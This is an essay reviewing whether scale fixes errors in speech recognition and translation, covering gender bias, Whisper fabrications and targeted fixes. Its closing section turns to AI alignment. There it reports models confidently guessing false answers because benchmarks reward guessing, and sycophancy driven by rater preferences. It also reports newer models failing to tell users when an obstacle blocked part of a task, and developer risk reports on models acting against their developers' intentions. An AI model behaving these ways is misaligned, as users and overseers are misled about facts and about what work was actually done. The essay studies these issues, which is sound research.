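| TowerBase | 12.3% | 78.4% | 22.6% | 85.6% |
| TowerInstruct | 36.7% | 72.9% | 52.0% | 75.2% |
| OPUS-MT | 6.1% | 70.1% | 20.6% | |
| NLLB-200 | 30.2% | 79.6% | 41.8% | |
| mBART | 38.5% | 83.2% | 46.5% | |

Llama 2 and TowerBase did worse than chance because they usually gave both sentences in a pair the same gender. About three quarters of the pairs they got right involved mostly female professions. Those pairs are easier because the stereotype makes the feminine form more likely when the pronoun is "she", and the general masculine default makes the masculine form more likely when it is "he". With "mechanic", the stereotype and the default both make the masculine form more likely, even when the pronoun is "she",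 and neither model ever produced the Italian feminine form. TowerInstruct's correct pairs were split almost evenly between mostly female and mostly male professions.

Instruction tuning raised accuracy for women by 29 points but lowered it for men by 5.5. Manna and colleagues describe this as a redistribution rather than a uniform improvement. Part of the drop for men may come from how the test measures accuracy, because it counts translations with no detectable gender as errors, and their share rose from 10.3% to 12.8%.

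All three LLMs have 7 billion parameters, so comparing them gives evidence about the type of training, not size. The version of NLLB-200 tested has only 600 million parameters, but its minimal-pair accuracy was more than twice Llama 2's.

A model's attention heads determine how much each word draws on the others. After further pretraining on translations, the weight on "she" in two of these heads rose from about 0.11 to about 0.17 while the model was writing the profession. But the translations did not improve until after instruction tuning, so TowerBase had apparently learned to pick up the pronoun without using it to choose the profession's gender.

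General instruction tuning may not have the same effect. The chat-tuned version of Llama 2 did no better than the base model in tests by Sant and colleagues. Prompts that mentioned gender bias did not help, nor did prompts with example translations showing women in atypical roles. Its Spanish accuracy rose to 65.0% only when the examples also included a step-by-step explanation of whom the pronoun referred to. The same prompt cut the stereotype gap from 32.0 to 22.1 points but slightly lowered translation quality.

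### Newer models follow the pronoun more often

The best evidence of progress comes from a follow-up, *From Gender Priors to Contextual Disambiguation in MT* (Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues, November 2026). It added German, French and Spanish, a newer base model (Gemma 2), and two translation models built on it.

| Model | Parameters | Minimal-pair accuracy, Italian | Minimal-pair accuracy, Spanish | Masculine default, Italian | Masculine default, Spanish |
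|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 7 billion | 12.9% | 16.4% | 85.8% | 85.6% |
| TowerInstruct | 7 billion | 33.3% | 43.6% | 76.3% | 77.7% |
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 10.2% | 20.4% | 85.7% | 87.4% |
| GemmaX2 | 9 billion | 43.2% | 72.2% | 78.1% | 73.4% |
| TowerPlus | 9 billion | 64.3% | 87.0% | 89.1% | 92.8% |

TowerPlus got both sentences right in 87.0% of the Spanish pairs, much better than any result in the earlier tests. Most of the improvement came from its post-training, because its base model, Gemma 2, was about as weak as Llama 2. GemmaX2 has the same base model and number of parameters but did considerably worse.

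TowerPlus followed pronouns best but also had the strongest masculine default in all four languages, stronger than Gemma 2's. Instruction tuning weakened the default in the March study and again in GemmaX2, so the effect depends on the particular training.

Manna and colleagues then switched off the attention heads that gave the most weight to the pronoun. In TowerInstruct, disabling 4 of 1,024 heads changed 74.3% of the correct feminine translations into Italian to masculine ones, but only 9.5% of the correct masculine ones to feminine. In TowerPlus, disabling 7 of 672 heads reduced the effect to 27.2% and 0.6% respectively. Switching off randomly chosen heads had almost no effect. The models therefore often rely on these heads to override a masculine default, but hardly use them to produce masculine forms. TowerPlus was harder to disrupt, possibly because it spreads the gender information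 over more of the network.

An LLM did similarly well in a test of translation from German. In *Are All Spanish Doctors Male?*, Kappl (2025) tested systems on translating 288 German sentences into seven languages. German marks gender on the noun itself, so "die Managerin" can only be a woman, and a translator doesn't have to work out whom a pronoun refers to. Commercial systems still made many mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini was the most accurate in all seven languages. It got 95.8% of genders right in Spanish and 75.5% in Italian, compared with 66.8% and 52.0% for Google Translate.

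Factors other than scale could explain the results here too. SYSTRAN, which combines grammatical rules with statistics, scored 94.1% in Spanish, and the test had too few sentences to distinguish that from GPT-4o-mini's score. Its rules helped little in Russian, where it scored 37.0%. All the systems did poorly in Russian, and GPT-4o-mini scored only 55.4%. Some acceptable Russian translations may have been counted as errors. Staliūnaitė, Cheng and Vlachos (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias*, point out that Russian speakers use the masculine word for "doctor" even for a woman, because the feminine one is considered rude.

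Current products still make mistakes of this kind. In July 2026, ChatGPT translated "the housekeeper" as the feminine "la governante" in a sentence where the pronoun was "he", as it had in March 2025. This is a hard test, because the masculine "il governante" normally means a ruler in Italian. One sentence can't show how often ChatGPT gets genders wrong.

### Larger models of the same family

Few researchers have varied only the size of a translation model and measured how accurately it translates gender. In *A Tale of Pronouns*, Attanasio, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2023) tried five sizes each of two instruction-tuned models, Flan-T5 and mT0, but the smaller ones translated too badly to be worth testing for bias. In Spanish, the largest Flan-T5 (11 billion parameters) got 65.1% of genders right, and the largest mT0 (13 billion) got 52.5%. For women in mostly male professions, the figures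 were about 39% and 12%. When either model got a gender wrong, the pronoun had usually contributed little to its choice of word.

A study of another task suggests how model size might affect stereotyping in translation. *Fewer Errors, but More Stereotypes?* (2022) compared models of different sizes within three families on working out whom a pronoun refers to. Larger models made fewer gender errors, but a larger share of those errors followed the stereotype. Larger models may still harm fewer people. For example, if errors fell from 20% to 10% of sentences while the stereotypical share rose from 60% to 75%, stereotypical errors would fall from 12% to 7.5% of sentences.

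*EuroGEST* (2025) measured how strongly language models favour stereotypical sentences in 30 languages. As Qwen 2.5 grew from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, its preference became stronger for all but three of the stereotypes tested, and instruction tuning did not consistently reduce it. The sentences had no pronoun that could contradict the stereotype. This fits the idea that larger models copy the associations in their training text more faithfully, though a preference between sentences is not a translation error.

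### When the sentence gives no cue

WinoMT mostly tests whether a system uses the gender information in a text, but much ordinary text contains none. *GAMBIT+* (Filandrianos, Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a sentence about a professor who delivers a lecture on quantum mechanics to a full auditorium. Nothing in the sentence indicates the professor's gender, so the masculine and feminine translations are equally faithful.

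Translation systems usually choose the masculine when the source text doesn't indicate gender. In 2024 tests by Sant and colleagues, about 75% to 94% of the gendered words were masculine when the English had no cue, and the feminine ones mostly described stereotypically female roles. Systems also favor the masculine when the target language has a neutral option, such as "they" in English. *Translate With Care* (2025) tested translation into English from languages without grammatical gender. Google Translate wrote "he" 75.3% of the time and "she" 19.5%, and GPT-4 similarly favored masculine pronouns.

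Basque has no grammatical gender and no separate words for "he" and "she", so many WinoMT sentence pairs became identical when Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez (2026) translated them into Basque for *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language*. They ran the resulting 1,827 sentences through 15 systems, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and every system favoured masculine forms in both Spanish and French. The most extreme case was housekeepers, whom the systems usually translated as men even though 96.5% of housekeepers in the Basque Country are women. Nurses were the only profession that several systems consistently translated as mostly female.

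The study included two model families at two sizes. The table shows the correlation between the share of women in each profession and the share of feminine translations. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match in pattern.

| Model | Basque to Spanish | Basque to French |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Latxa 3.1, 8 billion | 0.27 | 0.31 |
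| Latxa 3.1, 70 billion | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| NLLB-200, 3.3 billion | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 |

The larger model tracked the labour market more closely in all four comparisons, although with only 78 professions, each difference could be due to chance. Training on Basque, which distinguishes Latxa from Llama, helped about as much as the extra parameters or more. A system could also correlate well with the real figures but get the overall proportions wrong, for example by making 5% of mechanics and 20% of nurses female.

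Whether a translation system should match employment statistics is also debatable. Spanish and French traditionally use the masculine when a person's gender is unknown, so some readers would consider the masculine correct. Others would want equal numbers of masculine and feminine translations, a neutral wording, or both translations side by side. A developer has to choose among these standards before anyone can judge whether a default has improved.

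Staliūnaitė and colleagues chose equal probabilities. They generated 128 translations of each sentence and measured how evenly these were divided between the genders, using entropy:

entropy = − Σ p(gender) · log₂ p(gender)

An even split between masculine and feminine translations gives an entropy of 1 bit, a 90–10 split about 0.47 and complete agreement 0. By the researchers' standard, a good model should have low entropy when the sentence contains "she" and high entropy when it contains "they". They tested OPUS-MT and M2M-100 and found that accuracy on sentences with a clear pronoun did not guarantee suitable uncertainty on sentences without one. Debiasing OPUS-MT also affected the two kinds of sentence independently. A developer who measures only WinoMT accuracy could therefore release a model that follows pronouns better but still translates nearly every doctor of unspecified gender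 as a man.

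## Targeted fixes compared with growth

Several failures shrank while systems grew, but developers were also working on some of them directly. For example, Google Translate's gender gap in Spanish nearly closed while Google was working on both gender bias and translation in general. Developers have a reason to fund more targeted work if they credit it for such a change, but can wait for the next model if they credit growth.

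### Why release histories cannot assign credit

Successive releases usually differ in training data, design and search method at once. The tests change too; for example, Faria and colleagues corrected the Switchboard transcripts. Metzger and colleagues acknowledge that their 16 systems came from teams with different data and training procedures, and they don't use the comparison to judge particular methods.

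Even a complete record of what changed might not settle the matter. Suppose a company releases a small recogniser, and later a large one that also includes a fix for some failure. These are invented error rates for the four possible systems:

| | Without the fix | With the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | 20% | 14% |
| Large model | 12% | 4% |

The public sees only the 20% and the 4%. If we count growth first, the larger model removes 8 points and the fix removes another 8. If we count the fix first, it removes 6 points and growth removes 10. The fix removes 2 more points on the large model than on the small one, so 2 of the 16 points depend on having both. Measuring this requires all four systems, and a company has little reason to train the two it won't release.

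Applying a fix to a finished model and testing the model before and after is much cheaper. Researchers have done this for instruction tuning and gender, but not for the distilled translation model's balanced data or for the effect of audio compression on accents.

### Recordings of under-served speakers

A common remedy for an error gap is to collect more speech from the people a system serves badly. Howard University and Google have recorded about 600 hours of African American English. The Speech Accessibility Project, which the University of Illinois runs with support from five large technology companies, records people with conditions such as Parkinson's disease and cerebral palsy. Google's Project Euphonia has also trained recognisers for individual speakers with impaired speech. To show that a collection has improved recognition, researchers have to test the same system before and after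 training on it.

In *It feels like we're not meeting the criteria*, Ezema, Chandler and colleagues (2025) ran such a test on Whisper large-v2 in an American tutoring programme. The programme's software transcribes online maths lessons and labels useful remarks, such as asking a student to explain an answer. Coaches use the results to advise tutors. Human coders found useful remarks in 27.1% of Black tutors' utterances and 23.3% of white tutors', a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. Using Whisper's transcripts, the software found them in 20.2% and 19.8%, so the difference almost disappeared.

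The researchers then fine-tuned Whisper by training it further on a small set of examples, about 8,000 utterances from Black tutors and as many from white tutors. They tested the result on other utterances.

| | Black tutors' WER | White tutors' WER | Absolute gap (points) | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 44% | 32% | 12 | 1.38 |
| After | 35% | 28% | 7 | 1.25 |

The gap partly closed on both measures. The labelling software also became more accurate for Black tutors, while its accuracy for white tutors did not change. But on a related measure of overall error, the improvement was not significantly larger for Black tutors, so some of the narrowing could be due to chance.

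The training recordings came from the same programme as the test, and probably included some of the same voices. Whisper may therefore have adapted to maths lessons and the tutors' microphones as well as to the tutors' speech. A version trained only on white tutors would have helped separate these causes. Ezema and colleagues also did not measure whether fine-tuning made Whisper worse on speech outside the lessons.

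A second attempted fix was to train the labelling software on Whisper's faulty transcripts so that it would handle errors better. This narrowed the gap mostly by making the software less accurate for white tutors.

### Removing silence before transcription

The simplest fix for fabrication is a voice activity detector, which cuts out audio that seems to contain no speech and leaves the recogniser unchanged. Software of this kind discarded whispered speech before it reached Qwen3-ASR. Barański and colleagues compared two detectors with other methods, using Whisper large-v3 and speech with added sounds, as in their other tests.

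| Method | Transcripts with a detected fabrication | WER |
|---|---|---|
| No fix | 21.3% | 104.8% |
| Whisper's setting for skipping long silences | 14.6% | 39.8% |
| WebRTC detector | 12.5% | 68.3% |
| Silero detector | 0.2% | 8.0% |
| Filter for loops and known phrases | 0% | 17.1% |
| Silero detector and filter | 0% | 6.5% |

The filter was bound to score zero fabrications, because the researchers detected them by looking for the same loops and phrases that the filter deletes. Its word error rate shows that errors remained. The Silero detector had a much lower word error rate than the filter, and the two together had the lowest.

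A voice detector can mistake noise for speech. *Calm-Whisper* (Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues, 2025) reports that a version of the Silero detector correctly classified only 61% of recordings in a collection of environmental sounds, which would let much of the noise through to the recogniser.

### Retraining a few attention heads

Wang and colleagues looked for a fix inside Whisper large-v3. Each layer of its decoder has 20 self-attention heads, which draw on the text already written. Each head computes a weighted sum:

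head output = Σ (weight on an earlier piece of text) × (information from that piece)

The self-attention heads help the decoder continue a sentence, while information from the audio enters through other parts of the layer. Wang and colleagues suspected that some of these heads also cause the decoder to produce text when there is nothing to transcribe.

To find these heads, they ran the model on 8,732 short recordings of city noise, masking one head number at a time by setting its output to zero. Without masking, the model produced text for 99.97% of the recordings, and for more than half of them the text was just "so". Masking head 1 reduced how often the model produced text by more than 30%, and masking heads 6 and 11 had the next largest effects.

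Masking all three heads also made the model worse at recognising speech, so the researchers restored them and retrained only those heads on 105 hours of non-speech audio paired with blank transcripts.

| Version of large-v3 | Text produced for noise | WER, clean audiobooks | WER, harder audiobooks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.97% | 2.12% | 4.07% |
| Three heads masked | 24.10% | 3.57% | 5.98% |
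| Three heads retrained | 15.51% | 2.19% | 4.13% |
| Whole decoder retrained | 0.01% | 100% | 100% |

The fully retrained decoder had evidently learned to write nothing, which gives a word error rate of exactly 100%. Retraining only three heads avoided this and lowered accuracy on audiobooks by less than 0.1 points. It also reduced fabrications longer than five tokens from 742 to 91. A CTC model produced text for 13.5% of the same recordings without any repair, so a different design achieved about as much as the fix.

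The "three heads" are the heads with those numbers in all 32 decoder layers, or 96 of the 640 heads. Heads with the same number in different layers have no special connection, so the search was coarse. It found a set of parameters that can be retrained safely, but not three separate parts that cause fabrication.

### The cost of teaching silence

Training on blank transcripts can make a model ignore real speech. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* tested a Malaysian version of Whisper turbo that had been further trained on data that included non-speech audio. The Malaysian version wrote words for 9.3% of recordings of non-speech sounds, compared with 80.7% for the original turbo. But when a synthetic voice said phrases that Whisper often fabricates, such as "thank you for watching", the Malaysian version recognised 41.1% of them, compared with 68.0% for the original.

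The paper's remedy was to train on both kinds of example. It fine-tuned large-v3 in 33 configurations, each with and without 22,845 clips of such phrases spoken aloud. Adding the clips reduced fabrication on real recordings without speech in 31 of the 33 pairs, and improved recognition of the phrases in 32. These are the results for the version the paper considers best:

| Measure | Original large-v3 | Retrained version |
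|---|---|---|
| Words written for real recordings without speech | 99.9% | 47.8% |
| Spoken phrases recognised | 69.8% | 82.7% |
| WER, clean English audiobooks | 3.5% | 4.1% |
| Average character error rate, 58 languages | 30.5% | 39.8% |

The gain on spoken phrases may be overstated, because the test clips came from the same synthetic voices as the training clips. The loss across languages is more serious. All 66 retrained models did worse than the original on the 58 languages, although most did about as well on English audiobooks. Wang and colleagues measured accuracy only on English audiobooks, so their repair could have caused a similar loss that they did not detect.

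The two papers also differ on which parameters to change. When *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* adjusted only attention, using both kinds of example, the models still output words for at least 76% of the recordings without speech. Also adjusting the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, brought the rate as low as 24%. Attention alone was enough for Wang and colleagues, possibly because their recordings and training methods were different.

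### Selected data against more data

NVIDIA's Canary was an attempt to match Whisper with far less data. In *Less is More*, Puvvada, Żelasko and colleagues (2024) trained this 1-billion-parameter encoder-decoder model on 86,000 hours of speech in English, German, Spanish and French, compared with 5 million hours for Whisper large-v3. Canary made fewer errors than large-v3 on all 12 test sets in the four languages. On seven other English sets, its average word error rate was 6.50%, compared with 7.16% for large-v3.

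This comparison does not isolate the effect of selection. Canary was trained on far fewer languages and had a different encoder, which started from a model already trained on some of the same speech. The 12 test sets also came from three collections that had supplied some of Canary's training recordings. On Earnings22, a set of company earnings calls, Whisper did better (11.3% compared with 12.05%).

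Canary's results show roughly how much a targeted fix reduced one failure, producing text from audio that contains no speech. On 48 hours of music and noise, Whisper large-v3 produced 114.8 characters a minute. Canary produced 95.6 without special training, and 70.8 when its developers added 300 hours of non-speech audio to the training data. The added audio therefore accounts for about 25 of the 44 characters a minute separating the two systems, and all their other differences account for the remaining 19.

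Koluguri, Sekoyan and colleagues (2025) compared selection and quantity more cleanly in *Granary*. They trained the same 120-million-parameter design on two versions of a collection of English speech from the European Parliament. Their version excluded transcripts with repeated phrases, known fabrications or implausible speaking speeds. Its 14,000 hours gave an average error rate of 12.57%, compared with 12.68% for the 23,500 hours in an earlier project's version. Better labels may explain part of the result, because their transcripts were also new. Whisper large-v3 produced the transcripts for both versions, so even the smaller data set depended on a model trained on millions of hours.

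Sekoyan, Koluguri and colleagues (2025), in *Canary-1B-v2 & Parakeet-TDT-0.6B-v3*, trained the next Canary on much more data, 1.7 million hours in 25 languages. That total counts some recordings more than once because they served for both transcription and translation. The model had about as many parameters as the first Canary. The larger data set extended its coverage by 21 languages but did not improve its English. Its average error rate on the seven English sets was 7.28%, worse than the first Canary's and slightly worse than Whisper's.

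Selecting data still helped after that much training. When further training on the full collection brought no more improvement, the developers continued with about 15,000 hours, mostly from its best parts and balanced across languages. The error rate fell from 11.03% to 8.69% on the multilingual FLEURS test but rose from 8.31% to 10.33% on CoVoST 2, a noisier test. Gradually changing the mix reduced the CoVoST 2 error rate to 8.85% and kept the gain on FLEURS.

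### The reply from those who favour growth

Supporters of growth can answer that targeted data is still data. Sutton argued against building human knowledge into a system, and choosing better examples does not do that. This is a fair reply, but supporters who make it give up the idea that developers can add whatever data is easiest to get. Ezema and colleagues removed about a fifth of the errors for Black tutors with roughly 15 hours of speech. On Baidu's curve for speech, ordinary growth would need about twice the training data for the same reduction, which for large-v2 means another 680,000 hours. That curve comes from other models, so the comparison is only rough.

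Fixes may also work better on large pretrained models. Fifteen hours of lessons would not be enough to train a recogniser from scratch. There is weaker evidence that fixes keep improving as models grow. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, identified patterns in Whisper's encoder that distinguish recordings likely to cause fabrication, then shifted those patterns during transcription without changing the model's parameters.

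| Model | Fabrication rate before | Fabrication rate after | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper small | 72.6% | 14.1% | 81% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 86.9% | 27.3% | 69% |

These rates count recordings without speech that Whisper's own filters failed to reject. The fix lowered the rate by nearly the same number of points in each model, but the larger model had a higher rate both before and after. Large-v3 was also trained on different data, so its higher rate may not come from its size.

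NVIDIA's experiments do not support the reply either. Fine-tuning on selected data reduced the FLEURS error rate of the 1-billion-parameter Canary by more than 2 points, but did not lower the rate of an experimental 3-billion-parameter model. The two models had different encoders, so this too is weak evidence about the effect of size.

Supporters of growth also expect the next general model to outperform targeted fixes. This may have happened for some racial gaps, since large-v3 had similar error rates for Black and white Americans reading prompts. The tutoring programme might have gained as much by switching to large-v3 as by fine-tuning large-v2, but Ezema and colleagues did not test this. General releases are still far behind targeted fixes in reducing fabrication. The share of non-speech recordings for which the model produced words fell only from 98.8% with large-v2 to 89.9% with large-v3.

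### Which fixes survive into later releases

A fix is easy to lose if it is a setting outside the model. Whisper's own software has thresholds for rejecting silence, but vLLM, a program many companies use to run models, does not offer them. Retrained parameters are also hard to carry over to a new model, because its attention heads are different and developers would have to search again for the ones to retrain.

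Training data is easier to reuse. Canary's developers increased the non-speech audio in its training data from 300 hours to 36,000 for the second version, using recordings that the Granary filters had set aside. They did so partly because Whisper had generated many of the new model's training transcripts, and they worried that its fabrications would carry over. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* argues that filtering out fabricated transcripts is not enough, since that leaves almost no training examples in which the correct output is blank. This is plausible, but the paper did not test the models trained on such transcripts.

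There is less evidence of lasting fixes for accents. Metzger and colleagues point out that targeted methods exist but that nothing guarantees developers will use them in the next generation of models. For example, Meta's Omnilingual ASR had a 5.7-point higher error rate on Irish English than Google's Chirp 3, released a month earlier. The two companies had different aims and data, so the gap did not come from losing a particular fix. If developers added recordings of under-served speakers to the benchmarks they rerun before each release, they could tell whether a new model had lost an earlier improvement.

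## Whether the record says anything about alignment

Companies that build general AI models can also wait for a larger model to fix a failure or pay for separate work on it. Some of these failures concern alignment rather than capability, such as dishonesty or not telling the user when a task has gone wrong. The history of speech recognition and translation can support opposite forecasts about whether scale will fix them. Mishearing became rarer as speech recognisers grew, so dishonesty might become rarer too, but translation systems kept defaulting to masculine forms, so dishonesty might also persist.

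The case for expecting some alignment problems to persist has four steps:

1. In speech recognition and translation, failures shrank with scale if developers measured them, training penalised them and the data covered them.
2. Failures that did not meet all three conditions shrank erratically or not at all.
3. Some alignment properties of general models do not meet all three conditions either.
4. Developers therefore can't rely on scale to improve those properties and have to work on them separately.

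### Where the argument is loose

The first step has good support. In controlled experiments, more parameters or more audio reduced the word error rate (WER) on ordinary English speech over most of the range tested, but the gains became small near the top of that range.

Of the three conditions, penalties and data change the model itself, while a measurement only changes what developers know. Researchers have had a standard test for gender errors in translation since 2019, but Llama 2 scored no better in Spanish in 2024 than Google Translate had in 2019. Large improvements in following pronouns came from post-training, the stage after the main training run that shapes how a model behaves.

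The second step of the argument is weaker. Whisper medium fabricated much less often than Whisper tiny, even though no part of the training objective specifically penalized fabrication. Larger M2M-100 models also fabricated fewer translations in languages with a moderate amount of training data. The data probably covered those recordings and languages well, but that would mean good coverage was enough to reduce fabrication without a specific penalty. The word "erratically" is also so vague that hardly any result could contradict it.

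The evidence better supports the narrower claim that scaling does not remove errors that improve a model's training score. One such error is defaulting to the masculine for doctors. In the 2025 translation competition, a system trained on automatic quality scores probably made other such errors, since human evaluators ranked it considerably lower than those scores did.

Under this version, if training rewards some kind of dishonest behaviour in language models, that behaviour should persist as the models get larger. Evidence from speech recognition can't settle whether training does reward such behaviour, because that is a question about general models.

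### Safety scores that rise with capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked in *Safetywashing* how closely scores on AI safety tests follow general capability. The 26 chat models they tested, including the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, are weak by current standards, but the method can be used on any set of models.

They first collected each model's results on 12 tests of knowledge, mathematics and reasoning, and put all the tests on a common scale. A standard statistical technique, principal component analysis, then found the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most:

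capability score = Σ (weight of a test) × (model's standardised result on that test)

This single number accounted for 70.8% of the variation among the chat models. Ren and colleagues then calculated the correlation between the models' capability ranking and their ranking on each safety test. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means that more capable models tend to be less safe on that test. They did the same with training compute, using estimates for 21 of the models.

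Two of the tests measure how well a model's answers match human preferences. In Chatbot Arena, people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for one. In MT-Bench, an LLM grades answers to 80 multi-part questions using criteria meant to reflect what people prefer.

| Test | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | 62.1% | 61.5% |

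The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so these two alignment tests behaved much like additional capability tests.

An optimist can take this as good news, because people seem to prefer the answers of larger models even without special safety work. Ren and colleagues worry instead that a company could train a larger model and present its higher score as progress on safety, which they call safetywashing. Both readings are reasonable. People vote for useful answers, and more capable models give more useful answers. But the votes are weak evidence of whether a model admits ignorance when a confident answer would win more votes.

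Many other safety tests also correlated strongly with capability, but some did not, and Ren and colleagues found it difficult to predict which. They gave plausible arguments for and against treating alignment as separate from capability, and concluded that such arguments are unreliable without measurements. The analogy with speech recognition is another plausible argument of this kind, so their warning applies to it too.

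With at most 26 models, a measured correlation of 62% is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 30% to 80%. The models also differ in design, data and post-training, not just compute, so this method can't isolate the effect of scale any better than a release history can.

The result can also depend on how a test defines safety. Across the five Whisper sizes in Roll and Graham's study of accents, a test of accuracy for non-native speakers would have a correlation of 100% with model size, while a test of equality based on the error ratio would have a correlation of −100%.

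### Why guessing pays

Language models often state falsehoods confidently, a general form of fabrication. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues attribute this to how developers train and test the models. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, which has about 600 billion parameters, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

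The first part of their explanation concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. They compare writing a true statement with the easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid. The judging task uses an even mix of valid statements and errors, and the model counts as accepting a statement if it assigns it more than a certain probability. They prove that

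error rate when writing ≥ 2 × (error rate when judging) − (number of valid statements / number of possible errors) − δ

The term δ measures one kind of miscalibration, which Kalai and colleagues argue is small after ordinary pretraining. The middle term is tiny for birthdays, because each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones. So if a model misjudges 10% of statements about birthdays, at least about 20% of the birthday statements it writes will be false.

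A model can't work out a stranger's birthday from patterns in the data. For facts like this, an earlier result implies that the error rate after pretraining should be at least the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays appear once, the model should get at least 20% wrong. More text will repeat some of those birthdays, but it will also add new ones. If the share of facts that appear once stays the same, the minimum error rate does too.

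This does not make false statements inevitable. A model that always answered "I don't know" would make none, though it would be useless and a poor imitation of its training text. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a stronger result by Xu and colleagues, who proved in 2024 that no LLM can avoid hallucination on every possible input. The rate could still be very low on the questions people ask.

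The second part of the explanation is about why post-training has not solved the problem. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. If a model has a probability p of being right, then

expected score for guessing = p

expected score for "I don't know" = 0

Kalai and colleagues imagine two models with the same knowledge, one that admits uncertainty and one that always guesses. The one that guesses gets the higher score, because even a random guess at someone's birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, has a better expected score than admitting uncertainty. Developers who choose models by their scores will therefore tend to choose the one that guesses. Word error rate (WER) favours guessing in much the same way.

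Deducting points for wrong answers would change this. If a wrong answer costs c points,

expected score for guessing = p − c(1 − p)

which is positive only when p is greater than c / (1 + c). With a deduction of 3 points, guessing pays only if the model is more than 75% likely to be right. Kalai and colleagues want developers to change the scoring of the main benchmarks in this direction. They doubt that a few extra tests for hallucination would help much while most tests still favour guessing.

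Human judgement can create the same incentive. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that the people who rate answers for post-training often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* says that raters also prefer answers that agree with them. That preference would encourage sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. If developers train models to maximise such ratings, there is little reason to expect larger ones to flatter people less.

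Growth can still reduce the number of false statements, because a model that has learned more facts guesses less often. It may also help a model estimate its own chance of being right. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites work from 2022 in which larger models were reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, meaning that answers they rated 80% likely to be right were right about 80% of the time. But calibration is a capability, and a model with an accurate internal estimate can still present a guess as fact if its training favours guessing.

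### Errors that change from one run to the next

A more direct test of scale comes from Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study that includes researchers at Anthropic. They wanted to know whether more capable models fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by doing something different each time. They ran models repeatedly on the same task, usually at least 30 times, and split the error into two parts:

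error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

Bias is the consistent part of the error, and variance is the part that changes between runs. For coding tasks, they recorded whether a model's program passed each of a set of automatic checks. The arithmetic for a single check looks like this:

| Share of runs that pass | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
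| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 70% | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.70 |

Whisper's fabrications are an example of variance. They tended to change between runs, so running the model twice can expose them. A translation system that makes every mechanic a man has a bias, and a second run doesn't expose it because the system makes the same error again.

Hägele and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, to study the effect of size. They grouped the questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them, as a measure of difficulty. Larger models made fewer errors in every group, and performance improved fastest with size on the hardest questions. As size increased, the remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions but less consistent on the hardest ones, although the trend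 on the hardest questions was noisy.

Some of this may result from how incoherence is calculated. In the table, a model that goes from never passing a check to passing it in 20% of runs becomes more incoherent because it is sometimes right. On easy questions, a larger model may have eliminated its occasional errors and kept a few consistent ones. Higher incoherence is therefore not necessarily worse, and total error matters more to a user.

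The finding about long reasoning is harder to dismiss. Hägele and colleagues compared runs on the same question and found that errors were less consistent in the runs with longer reasoning, even though accuracy was similar. They found the same for coding runs with more actions. When they asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 a question about being disconnected, it gave a different response in nearly every run.

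They conclude that scale alone is unlikely to eliminate incoherence, and that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. That would be partly reassuring, because a plan that changes every time is less likely to succeed. But the experiments on model size measured whether answers to exam questions were correct, not whether larger models are more honest or flatter users less.

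### Two reports on current models

In OpenAI's tests of its newest models, one alignment property improved and another got worse. In November 2026, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported better results on demanding tasks and fewer improper actions in simulated workplaces. Most alignment scores were close to those of the previous model, GPT-6 Astra. But in two tests the new models more often failed to tell the user about an obstacle, such as a missing file, that had stopped them from doing part of the work.

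A user may rely on a finished-looking report without knowing that the model never opened one of the files. Similarly, a speech recogniser may leave out a sentence without marking the gap. The two releases differ in many ways, so the result does not isolate the effect of parameters or data, but it shows that a model can become more capable and better behaved in one respect while becoming less forthcoming in another.

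Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) considers the possibility that one of the company's models acts against its developers' intentions in a high-stakes setting, and rates the risk of catastrophic harm as low. The previous edition rated it "very low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the report.

Severe hidden misalignment in its new models seems unlikely to Anthropic, partly because of its experience with earlier ones. The company lists as a limitation that a model's capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale. In a small example from speech recognition, Whisper large-v3 inserted words into Indian-accented recordings, which someone who had tested only the medium version would not have expected.

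In October, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's case in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and they gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

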